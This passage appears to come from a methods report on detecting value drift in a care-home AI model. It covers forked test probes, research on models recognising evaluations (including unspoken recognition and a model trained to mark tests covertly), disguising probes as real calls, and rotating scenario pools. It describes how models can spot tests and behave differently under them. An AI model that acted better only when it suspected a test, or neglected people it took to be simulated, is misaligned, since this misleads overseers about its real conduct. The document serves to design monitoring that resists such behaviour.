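Dropout is mostly a problem in studies of people, because the operator of an AI agent decides when a fork takes the test, so the same agent appears in every round. The nearest equivalent is a reply that never finishes, as often happened with Kaplan's fine-tuned models. The operator should count these replies as a separate outcome, because discarding them is like leaving out the students who stopped answering. If several homes pool their results, the operator should also follow up with any home that stops sending them.

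Passing moods also matter less when testing an agent. An operator can run the same saved state many times and average out the random variation, whereas a student who answers the questionnaire in a bad week can't retake it as she would have in a good one. Any remaining difference between months comes from what the agent has learned or stored, which is what the home wants to measure.

Repeated items remain a problem wherever old probes can enter the agent's memory or training data. Self-description is also a problem, because a language model has learned from large amounts of text in which carers describe their own compassion, so it can produce the expected answer without any change in how it works. In Andric's study, models' self-ratings were a weak guide to their choices. The care home could still ask its assistant to rate its own care, provided the home charts those ratings separately from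 the assistant's conduct. If the self-rating stays at 9 while nurses see residents waiting longer for help, the manager should act on what the nurses see.

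## Experiments on whether a model recognises a test

Medical students know when they are filling in an empathy questionnaire. Nobody tells an AI agent that a call bell belongs to a test, but the agent may work it out. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and discussions of it can mix up four things that matter differently to the care home:

- The assistant can tell that a situation is a test, for instance because the simulated building is too quiet.
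- It says so, in its reply or in the reasoning it writes beforehand.
- It acts differently as a result, perhaps by going to a simulated resident when at work it would have finished the notes first.
- It remembers this particular probe from an earlier round.

An assistant could recognise a test and still treat the resident as it would in ordinary use, or behave better without mentioning the test. Most experiments measure whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, or whether it says it is being tested. Fewer measure whether its behaviour changes, and hardly anyone has studied whether models remember particular probes.

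### Telling a test from ordinary use

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first broad measurement of whether models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed nine leading models transcripts from a set of 1,000 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

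In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They compiled 20 questions to ask a model about each transcript. Most are direct questions about whether it was a test, but three are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. A question that works well with one model can fail with another, so they used a fifth of the data to choose up to five questions for each model. A transcript's score is the share of the model's answers that indicate it was a test.

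Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. If scores for tests and real conversations followed bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 could identify about two-thirds of tests while wrongly flagging one real conversation in ten. At the same rate of wrong flags, a model with an AUROC of 0.76 would identify about 39% of tests. The newest models in the study date from March 2026, so later ones may do better.

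The least recognisable benchmark was Petri, in which an AI auditor holds a new conversation with the model each time. The three leading models still gave it an average score of about 0.83. GPT-5.4 classified Petri conversations as tests about 62% of the time, compared with over 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 0.83 average overstates the models' skill at recognising tests, because in a separate two-question experiment, six models gave transcripts based on real coding sessions an average of about 0.5.

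Some cues are obvious, such as the sentence "We will also grade your final message" in one spreadsheet task. Claude and Gemini treated it as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical, reasoning that real work gets reviewed too. Other cues are stylistic, such as a request that seems planned in advance or lacks the informal follow-ups of a real conversation.

Models recognise tests partly by their format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people in the study by Needham and colleagues. Nayan and colleagues then varied format and purpose separately, so that some exam-style prompts came from real use and some casual ones from tests. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B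 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing.

Larger models seem to use more of the context. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain why, and another model sorted the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or obviously artificial details. In models with 12 to 14 billion, the share was still about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved the purpose of the prompt or a benchmark the model remembered. A model's explanation may not give the real reason for its answer, but a separate analysis of two of the models gave a similar result. The most influential 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger. All six models are small by current standards.

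### Why silence proves little

All these scores come from asking the model directly. Models rarely mention that they might be in a test without being asked. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal representations of six open models with their outputs. Like Nghiem and colleagues, they derived a direction from each model's activations. They did this by contrasting 16 prompts that presented the other party as a real user with 16 that presented it as an AI evaluator. At the best layer of every model, this direction distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7.

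The models then answered 1,000 prompts from that benchmark three times each. A judge found no stated awareness of being tested in 93.9% of replies from the model that mentioned it most often and 99.8% from the model that mentioned it least. The internal reading was also poorly correlated with which prompts produced a mention. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was weaker than the best result from a random direction. However, pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side made several models mention tests more often, so the internal signal can affect what a model says.

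Mentions can even fall while recognition rises. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

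A manager who tracked only the mentions would have concluded that recognition had fallen by about four-fifths, although it had more than tripled by the other measure.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models mentioned a possible test extremely rarely. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate of such mentions stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. It averaged 2.7% when the relevant cue came in the user's message and 0.9% when it came through a tool. In the care home, a probe sent as a message might therefore produce more mentions than one sent through the call-bell system, even if the assistant recognised both equally often.

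Donnelly and colleagues showed that a model can learn to signal that it recognises a test while saying almost nothing about it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then used the sign as the correct label to evaluate three methods of detecting recognition from the model's activations. Across four sets of prompts, the best versions of the three methods had median AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63. On one set, none did clearly better than chance.

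This doesn't contradict Heidari and colleagues, whose method only had to distinguish benchmark prompts from chats. Donnelly and colleagues asked whether the model itself had taken a given prompt for a test, which is what an operator would need to know. Their answer key is also limited, because the sign appeared mostly on exam-style questions. In two sets of tasks for agents, it appeared in at most 6.3% of cases, even when the model was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about an interrupted task in a simulated care home.

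### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts the manager's chart only if it changes what the assistant does, and experiments seem to disagree on whether it does. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a piece of code handles) when it recognised a test, and to leave them out in real use. Adjusting the model's activations towards real use made it add type hints less often during tests. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary of *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and the answers changed little or not at all.

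Both results can hold, because the experiments changed different things. Hua and colleagues built the link between recognition and behaviour into their model. They showed that such a link is possible and what it looks like, but did not show how often ordinary models have one. Knecht and colleagues changed the sentence in which a model mentions a test, but the model may still recognise the test without that sentence. If a care-home assistant has learned that nobody gets hurt in a simulation, deleting "this may be a test" from its reasoning would not remove what it has learned.

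Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between passages that mentioned a test and the rest of a model's reasoning, then held 5,000 of them at their ordinary average activity. This almost eliminated mentions of tests. One model, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, including in runs where it had not mentioned a test. The loss of these mentions accounted for only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals.

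About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons also push the model directly towards refusing. This complicates other experiments that adjust activations. If researchers turn down a model's recognition of tests and it becomes less cautious, they may also have turned down its caution directly.

Other studies do find that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues report that Schoen and others changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about tests, and that Abdelnabi and Salem found effects whose size and direction varied between models. A small average effect could therefore hide large effects in opposite directions. This uncertainty already affects evaluations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

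Telling a model that it is in a test can itself change how the model behaves. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. They complied less often after either statement, so better behaviour under a "test" label does not prove that a model is trying to impress whoever is assessing it.

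Kaplan checked whether models recognising the tests had affected his own measurements of drift. Among the 30 self-interest scenarios, drift was no smaller in those that looked most like tests. But with 30 scenarios, a correlation of up to about 0.36 in either direction would not be statistically significant. His AI judges also gave the probes an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, so the check can't show how the models behave when they don't suspect a test.

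Kaplan's counts of explicit mentions of being tested agree better with the results of Knecht and colleagues. The unmodified Qwen model mentioned being tested on 11 to 15% of probes. When 100 harmful medical exchanges came before each probe, it did so on 75%, yet its answers did not drift. Kaplan calls these counts exploratory because he narrowed his list of words after seeing the data. He also notes that his checks do not cover a model that hides drift on purpose.

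### When recognition grows between rounds

For a single test, the main worry is that the model behaves better than it would at work. Repeated probing compares two versions, so the size of the error matters less than whether it is the same in both. Suppose a version recognises a share *p* of the probes. If *t* is its average score on those and *w* its average on probes it takes for real, then

score = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

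The care home wants to know *w*. Suppose the frozen copy recognises 40% of probes and scores 8 on those and 7 on the rest, for an average of 7.4. Over two years, the live agent's score on situations it takes to be real falls to 6.5, while its score on tests it recognises stays at 8. If the fork also recognises 40% of probes, its average is 7.1, so the chart shows a loss of 0.3 points when the true loss is 0.5.

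Equal recognition therefore cancels only in part. It no longer makes the assistant look better than it is, but the comparison registers just 60% of the decline, and if both versions recognised every probe it would register none. The cancellation is complete only if behaviour in recognised tests declines as much as behaviour at work. When recognition grows in the live agent, the errors can be worse:

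| Scores on recognised tests and at work | Recognised by frozen copy | Recognised by fork | True change at work | Change on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in tests, 7 at work | 40% | 40% | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 8 in tests, 7 at work | 40% | 60% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 8 in tests, 7 at work | 40% | 60% | 0 | +0.2 |
| 5 in tests, 8 at work | 20% | 40% | 0 | −0.6 |

In the second row, care declines, but the chart shows no change because the assistant recognises more of the tests. The assistant in the last row ignores simulated residents because it recognises that they aren't real. Its care for real residents has not changed, but as it recognises more tests, the chart shows a serious decline. The null test can't reveal either problem, because an unchanged agent recognises the same share of probes both times.

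Nobody has measured how fast test recognition grows in a deployed agent, but it changes during training. Feng and colleagues followed the open model OLMo 3 through its training and found that it mentioned tests substantially more often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the 32-billion-parameter version, Heidari and colleagues found possible signs of stated test awareness in 0.9% of replies from the base model and 6.1% after the final stage. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during training. An assistant that keeps retraining on its own work might also become more likely to recognise tests.

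Knowing how tests are designed may also raise a model's safety scores, as *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) suggests. Donnelly and colleagues note that this can happen without any mention of a test. A care-home assistant that reads staff messages could learn that the monthly check falls on the first Tuesday and what the manager hopes to see.

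A longer context alone might make a model more likely to recognise a test. When Kaplan placed 100 correct medical exchanges before each probe, his model mentioned tests on 39% of the probes. The exchanges contained nothing harmful and were not about testing, though their repetitive format may have looked artificial. Ordinary experience may also make recognition more likely. Two years of real nights have exposed the live agent to how residents talk and how often the lift breaks down, so it may now recognise a simulation that it would have taken as real at release. The frozen copy has no such experience and therefore has less to compare the simulation with.

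### What a fork removes and what it leaves

Deleting each fork keeps memories of the probes out of the live agent, but the next fork still inherits everything the live agent has learned about real work, including whatever helps it spot a simulation.

A fork also does not help if the probes reach the live agent by another path. A supplier might train its next model on customers' logs, a nurse might paste a test record into the shift notes, or the home might publish its battery of probes. One precaution is to give each simulated resident an ordinary name that nobody in the home has, then search the live agent's notes and training files for those names.

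The operator can't search a supplier's training data but can test whether the agent is familiar with the probes. The operator gives the fork the first half of some old probes and of some unused ones, and asks it to continue them. If the fork reproduces details of the old probes more often than details of the unused ones, and the frozen copy does not, the live agent has probably seen the old probes. Failure to reproduce the details would not prove that the agent hasn't seen them, since it may recognise a situation without being able to recite it.

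Researchers do not appear to have given the same test repeatedly to an agent with persistent memory and tracked whether it recognises the test. They could start with several duplicates of one agent, all doing the same simulated work. Each month, they would probe half of the duplicates directly and the other half through forks. Any rise in recognition in the group probed through forks would come from ordinary experience, and the difference between the groups would come from memory of the probes. The researchers could then weaken care by a known amount in some duplicates and measure how much of the loss the probes miss because the agents recognise them.

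### Tracking recognition in each round

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. The operator records the fork's response to a probe before asking whether the situation was a test, so the question can't affect the response. The operator then deletes the fork. The frozen copy is asked the same question about the probe, and both versions are asked it about a similar number of real calls.

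The real calls are necessary because an agent may become more suspicious of everything. With yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is

(1 + share of probes called tests − share of real calls called tests) / 2

If the fork labels 50% of probes and 20% of real calls as tests in spring, its AUROC is 0.65. If those figures are 70% and 20% in autumn, the AUROC rises to 0.75 because the fork has become better at telling probes from real calls. If they are 70% and 40%, the AUROC is still 0.65, and the fork has only become more likely to label either kind as a test. That could also be dangerous, since an assistant that ignores simulated residents might begin to ignore real ones. The manager should therefore chart both percentages as well as the AUROC. With 40 probes and 40 real calls, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05 even if the answers are independent, so a slow rise will show only over many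 rounds.

The wording of the question strongly affects the model's answer. For some transcripts in *EvalDetectBench*, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the aim was to measure performance, but nearly always said that they came from a benchmark. The operator needs several wordings and should keep them fixed, even if others would work better later. Li and colleagues also found that a model's writing style affects how natural a transcript looks. The fork and the frozen copy may write differently, so it helps to ask some of the questions about only the opening of a situation, before either version has replied.

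An agent's answer afterwards does not show that it recognised the test while it was acting, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly. Unprompted mentions of a test are worth counting as a second measure, but their absence does not show that the agent failed to recognise the test. The scoring rules in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separate moral reasoning, such as "I should not leave her alone", from the belief that somebody is testing, such as "They want to see whether I leave her alone". The rules also separate tests of ability from tests of conduct, which matters because an assistant that suspects a test of its note-taking may neglect the resident to finish the notes.

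The operator can also estimate how much recognising a probe raises the score, by telling a few extra forks and frozen copies that they are in the monthly test. In the earlier example, this would raise the frozen copy's score from 7.4 to 8. The copy already recognised 40% of the probes, so the 0.6-point gain comes from the other 60%, and recognising a probe raises its score by 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 point on average. A rise of 20 percentage points in recognition would then add about 0.2 points to the overall score. This correction is rough, because being told about a test may affect an agent differently from working it out.

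Finally, before the first round, the operator can rank the scenarios by how much they look like tests. Kaplan's judges did this afterwards. Ranking in advance is safer than sorting the scenarios each month by whether the fork says it recognised them as tests, because its answers could change along with its behaviour. If the live agent's score falls on the least test-like scenarios but holds steady on the most test-like ones, the manager should suspect that the average understates the decline.

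## Disguising and rotating the probes

An assistant that learns to recognise its tests can make the home's chart rise or fall without any change in how it cares for real residents. The operator can reduce this risk by making probes look like ordinary work and by not repeating any of them too often. Covert testing of doctors, pharmacists and airport staff offers some guidance on both.

### Actors who pose as patients

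An unannounced standardised patient is an actor or fieldworker who visits a clinic or pharmacy with a rehearsed complaint and records what the staff do. The staff have usually agreed to such visits but don't know which patient is the actor. In *Quality of care for tuberculosis and HIV in the private health sector*, researchers asked general practitioners in Durban and Cape Town for consent and told them to expect up to three actors over six months, but did not disclose the symptoms. In *It's not what you do it's the way that it's measured*, pharmacy staff did not know when the actors would come, how many there would be or which ailments they would present. Each pharmacy was due four visits in eight weeks, in random order.

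In *Does increased provider effort improve quality of care?*, the actors began with a fixed statement and gave further details only if the clinician asked a relevant question. A care probe can follow the same rule. The simulated resident says she is tired, but mentions her numb hand only if the assistant asks how she feels. This shows the operator whether the assistant checks for needs she hasn't mentioned.

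Reported rates of clinicians detecting the actors are fairly low. In King's study, health workers in Tanzania detected 5% of them. The review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* gives 3% for three earlier reports. These figures may be too low, because many studies don't report detection. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025) found no information on it in 48 of 128 articles. Clinicians may also suspect an actor without reporting it, or suspect a real patient. King's team therefore asked for details of each suspected visit and checked whether the clinician was right.

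In Tanzania, staff detected actors more often in rural facilities, where an outsider was more obvious, than in busy urban ones. To avoid this problem, the South African researchers chose areas with enough black African residents that their actors would not stand out. A care home with thirty residents is more like the rural facilities, because the assistant has good reason to question a call from a resident it has no record of. The operator can add an admission record, dated a few days earlier, to the notes of both versions, or base the probe on a resident already in those notes. In the second case, the marker for finding leaked probes must be something other than an unusual name, such as an unusual object in the room.

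Actors also have limits that real patients don't. The actors in *Does increased provider effort improve quality of care?* accepted finger-prick tests but refused X-rays and blood draws from a vein. A clinician could find such refusals odd, although real patients refuse tests too. Similarly, if an assistant in a simulated home calls a nurse and nobody ever answers, it may work out that the home is not real.

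Researchers often exclude detected visits from the analysis. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, pharmacists were to telephone the researchers with the date, time and drug whenever they suspected an actor, so that any visit they had identified could be excluded. The remaining visits may be unrepresentative, since the most attentive pharmacists may also be the best at spotting actors.

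If an operator compares a live agent with a frozen copy and drops the tests that each one detects, the live agent can appear to decline when it hasn't. Suppose both versions score 9 on ten obviously staged scenarios and 7 on thirty others, for an average of 7.5. The live agent recognises the ten staged scenarios as tests, and the frozen copy recognises none. Dropping those ten from only the live agent's results lowers its average to 7, so it appears to have lost half a point. The operator should drop a scenario for both versions or for neither, and report the results with and without the detected scenarios.

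A low detection rate per visit also adds up over many visits. If the assistant recognised each probe independently with a probability of 5%, it would recognise at least one in 79% of weeks with 30 probes. A doctor who has spotted one actor may start looking for the next, but a fork can't do this because it receives only one probe.

### False weapons in real luggage

Airports covertly test X-ray screeners during ordinary work. A technique called threat image projection inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, then sees a message that the threat was false or that she missed one. The airport can then measure her hit rate (the share of false threats she stops) under real working conditions, including queues and boredom.

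A hit rate alone can't separate skill from caution, because a screener who stopped every bag would never miss a threat. Signal detection theory combines the hit rate *H* with the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of harmless bags she stops:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A screener with 80% hits and 10% false alarms has a *d*′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A second screener with 90% hits and 20% false alarms has the same *d*′. She stops more bags but is no better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. The care home can make the same calculation if some of its probes involve residents who need nothing.

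The immediate feedback trains screeners as well as testing them, which complicates the measurement. If the image library is small, a screener may learn to recognise a particular pistol at a particular angle. Her hit rate would then rise even though she was no better at finding unfamiliar weapons. How much screeners memorise should depend on the size of the library and how often each image reappears. An airport can check for memorisation by comparing hit rates for familiar images with those for newly added ones.

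The direct equivalent in a care home would be a false call during the live agent's shift. This would be realistic, but the agent would remember the test, and the call would take time from residents who need help. The operator can get most of the realism by replaying a real shift to a fork of the agent and inserting one false call.

### Probes built from real conversations

OpenAI researchers published a method for building tests from real conversations in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed it further in June 2026. They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, and made their test cases as follows:

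1. They sampled users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations.
2. They kept each conversation up to the sampled message and removed everything after it.
3. The new model wrote the next reply.
4. Another model graded the reply for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or encouraging emotional reliance.
5. After release, they applied the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compared the rates.

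Models rarely identify these cases as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work, each in a fresh context. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 98.9 to 100% of those from conventional evaluations. In its written reasoning, the model cited obvious cues in the conventional tests, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

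Reasoning about graders and oversight was also rare, appearing in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. In the conventional evaluations, the rate ranged from 0.8% to 76%.

The result is encouraging for disguise, but it comes from a chat model without the care-home assistant's two years of memories. If the operator replayed last month's calls, the live agent might remember them. It would be safer to fork the agent on Monday night and give the fork Tuesday's calls, which neither the fork nor the frozen copy has seen.

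The method predicted large changes better than small ones. When the rate of a prohibited kind of content changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's collection of deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in their pipeline, which mattered most where rates had changed little.

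Slow drift consists of small changes, so such a bias could hide it. Comparing against the frozen copy removes the bias if it affects both versions equally. Both versions should also answer calls from the same week. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category varied more within one model's period of use than between successive models, though changes to the model's instructions during those periods may partly explain this.

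Real conversations can also favour one version, because they contain earlier replies by a model. Li and colleagues had six models write the replies in coding conversations and then judge which conversations were tests. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the judgements. Removing up to nine messages from the end and having another model rewrite them did not eliminate the effect. In the care home, recent calls contain the live assistant's own words, which may look more natural to it than to the frozen copy. The operator can start some probes before the assistant has said anything, and can take half the conversations from the weeks just after approval, when the assistant still wrote much as the frozen copy does.

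Most real calls do not test care very hard, so the operator can change one detail in a real shift. For example, a resident who rang about her glasses might now mention a numb hand. The operator still needs written scenarios for rare problems, because real calls would contain too few of them. A home that handles 200 calls a day would have about 73,000 a year, and a failure that occurred in 5 of every 100,000 calls would appear only three or four times in that year.

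### The privacy cost

Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, removed identifying information automatically, and published only overall rates. These exclusions protect users, but they also limit the results to part of ChatGPT's traffic.

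Informed consent is harder to get in a care home, where some residents cannot give it and a relative or legal representative may have to decide for them. Removing names gives little protection in a group of thirty, where a man's former trade and missing leg may be enough to identify him. Blanks in place of names would also show the assistant that it is being tested. If the operator invents new names, it has to make the same changes in both versions' notes, or the names in the replay will not match them. Running the replay on the home's own computers limits the exposure, since the assistant already holds these records, but sending them to an outside scorer exposes them to another party.

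Outside evaluators usually can't obtain private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. For 95% of the predictions, the real failure rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but much too rough to measure drift.

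The public data worked worst for the failures that matter most in agents, such as misreporting finished work. Errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they bear little resemblance to a night shift with call bells, supply orders and interruptions.

### Matching ordinary work

Before writing probes, the operator should measure features of real calls, such as their length and timing. It might find that the typical call takes four messages but one in ten takes more than fifteen, and that a third come at night. The probes should have a similar spread. If every probe takes exactly six messages and ends with a confession of pain, the agent could use that pattern to recognise probes.

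Timing can reveal a probe through the simulation's clock or the schedule of rounds. A fork from Monday night should start with its clock set to Monday night, because a jump of three weeks would contradict its notes. A fixed schedule, such as every Tuesday, can leak into those notes through staff messages. The operator can instead run a round each day with a probability of one in seven, which still averages one round a week but prevents anyone from learning the date in advance. However, the rounds would be unevenly spaced, and about 12% of fortnights would have none.

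Tools are harder to imitate because their replies depend on the state of the building. Williams and colleagues studied this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A language model played the part of the tools, and another model tried to tell the resulting session from the real one. With little supporting information, the simulated session passed as real in only 11.6% of comparisons. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost what guessing would give, once the simulator had four resources:

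- the original session, so that it could repeat real results and failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past requests to tools and their replies
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

For a care home, the equivalents are the original shift, a copy of the residents' records, a log of past replies from the call-bell and ordering systems, and read-only access to the supplier's catalogue. The log should include ordinary faults, because a simulated lift that never breaks down would be unusual. The operator can also repeat the comparison test with a separate model as the judge. The result has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 40 pairs and about 2.5 with 400.

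An imperfect simulation can distort behaviour even if the agent does not recognise the test. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator and misrepresent this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Most of their largest errors, including this one, seem to have come from differences between the test system and the real one rather than from changes in what users asked.

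Frequency may be the hardest feature to match. Suppose the home handles 1,400 real calls a week, and 14 of them involve a serious need that nobody has pointed out. If the operator runs 30 probes with such a need, 30 of the 44 serious cases that week are simulated. An assistant that knew these numbers would be right to put the chance that any one of these cases is a test at 68%. Surrounding each probe with ordinary calls would make it less conspicuous but not change that proportion.

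The operator can make probes harder to spot by testing needs that come up more often, such as an untouched meal or a resident who wants company. If 280 real calls a week involve a need of this kind, 30 simulated ones would make up only about 10% of the total. The live agent also never sees the probes sent to its forks, so it can't learn the true proportion from experience, though it could still learn it from a staff message or a published description of the testing programme.

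### Rotating a pool of scenarios

Suppose the operator has a pool of 300 scenarios and draws 30 a week. Each scenario then returns about every ten weeks, or roughly ten times in two years. If every draw is random, a scenario has a 10% chance of returning the next week and a 12% chance of not appearing for 20 weeks. If the operator instead shuffles the pool and works through all of it before reshuffling, each scenario appears once in every ten-week cycle, though the gap between consecutive appearances can still range from one to 19 weeks.

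If the operator also rotates through six wordings of each scenario, the same wording returns only about every 60 weeks. Rewording makes a scenario less familiar, but an agent may still recognise the underlying situation.

Since the operator deletes the forks, rotation mainly limits the damage from leaks. If one week's records get into the assistant's training data, a home that rotates has exposed a tenth of its pool, while a home that always uses the same 30 scenarios has exposed its entire battery. With random draws, five leaked weeks would expose about 41% of the pool.

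*Machine Psychometrics* compares this problem to item exposure and coaching in tests for people. Once a benchmark becomes a target, scores may measure familiarity with its format instead of the quality it was meant to assess. The paper recommends adaptive probes and program-generated scenarios so a model can't memorise a fixed list.

Educational testing has a technique for limiting such exposure. A computerised adaptive test picks the most informative question for each candidate, so without a limit it would use its best questions constantly. The test's designers can control how often a question appears by sometimes skipping it after the program has picked it:

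share of tests with the question = *P*(picked) × *P*(used if picked)

Suppose the care home's program picks scenarios on which the frozen copy scores near the middle, so it picks the numb-hand scenario in 60% of rounds. To limit that to 10%, the operator uses the scenario only one in six times the program picks it, and otherwise uses the next best one. Those replacements then appear more often, so the operator has to simulate many rounds and adjust all the limits together.

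Homes that share a pool need a joint limit on how often they use its scenarios. If 50 homes each drew 30 of the 300 scenarios at random every week, each scenario would almost certainly be in use somewhere. A supplier that trained on all their logs could see the whole pool within a week or two.

### What a frozen copy solves

Changing the questions makes scores harder to compare from week to week. If average scores on different scenarios have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average of 30 randomly drawn scenarios varies by about 0.2 points just because the scenarios differ. That is about ten times the monthly decline of 0.02 points imagined for the care home.

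Examination boards deal with changing questions by repeating some of them, called anchor items, in both versions of a test. Suppose last year's candidates averaged 70% on the anchors and 65% on the other questions, while this year's averaged 75% and 72%. Assuming that a difference in ability affects both parts equally, the board attributes 5 of the 7 extra points on the other questions to ability, matching the gain on the anchors, and the remaining 2 to easier questions. But if the two groups were equally able and this year's did better on the anchors only because those had leaked, all 7 points came from easier questions, and the board was wrong to attribute 5 of them to ability.

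An operator with a frozen copy does not need anchors for this purpose, since both versions answer every new probe. What remains is that some scenarios are more sensitive to a loss of care than others. Suppose the live agent now scores 0.8 points below the frozen copy on interrupted tasks but only 0.2 below on direct questions:

| Draw of 30 probes | Average difference from the frozen copy |
|---|---|
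| 20 interrupted tasks, 10 questions | −0.6 |
| 10 interrupted tasks, 20 questions | −0.4 |

If the first draw came in March and the second in April, the chart would show a recovery that never happened. Drawing a fixed number of each type of probe every week prevents this.

Sensitivity also differs between scenarios of the same type. To measure it, the operator could train a duplicate of the frozen copy to show less care, run the whole pool on both, and record the difference for each scenario. The operator could then replace a retired scenario with one of similar difficulty and sensitivity. The calibration would be approximate, since a copy trained to show less care may fail in different scenarios from an agent that has drifted.

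### Reading anchor and fresh probes together

Anchor probes still help show whether repetition has affected the results. The frozen copy starts each round from the same saved state, so it never becomes familiar with them. If successive forks of the live agent become familiar with the anchors, through a leak or retraining, the difference between the live and frozen versions will change on the anchors but not on probes that are new to both.

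The home could divide its 30 weekly probes into ten anchors, ten new probes, and ten from the rotating pool. In the table, "fall" means the live agent's score drops relative to the frozen copy's.

| Anchors | Fresh probes | First suspicion | Rival readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Drift | The live agent recognises both kinds as tests and neglects simulated people; it has learned something about the residents that the frozen copy lacks; the scorer dislikes its new style |
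| Fall | Steady | Wear from repetition | The anchors resemble calls it hears every night, and it has habituated to the real ones too; the anchors are more sensitive to a real decline |
| Steady | Fall | Care has declined, but recognition or rehearsal keeps the anchor scores up | The fresh probes are more sensitive; they are poorly disguised, and the agent neglects people it takes to be simulated; they involve a new routine that only the live agent knows |
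| Steady | Steady | No drift large enough to detect | The live agent recognises both kinds and behaves well in tests; gains on some dimensions hide losses on others |

In the second row, the manager should rule out habituation to real calls before she dismisses a fall as wear. The operator can give the anchors new names and wording but keep the same bell and need. If the score recovers, the live agent had probably become familiar with the probe's text. If it stays low, the next step is to run the habituation checks described earlier.

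The third row is the most worrying for a home that relies on a fixed battery. Suppose the live agent scores 0.1 points below the frozen copy on anchors and 0.6 below on fresh probes. Care may have fallen by 0.6 points, with rehearsal raising the anchor score by 0.5. Without fresh probes, the home would have seen only the 0.1-point drop.

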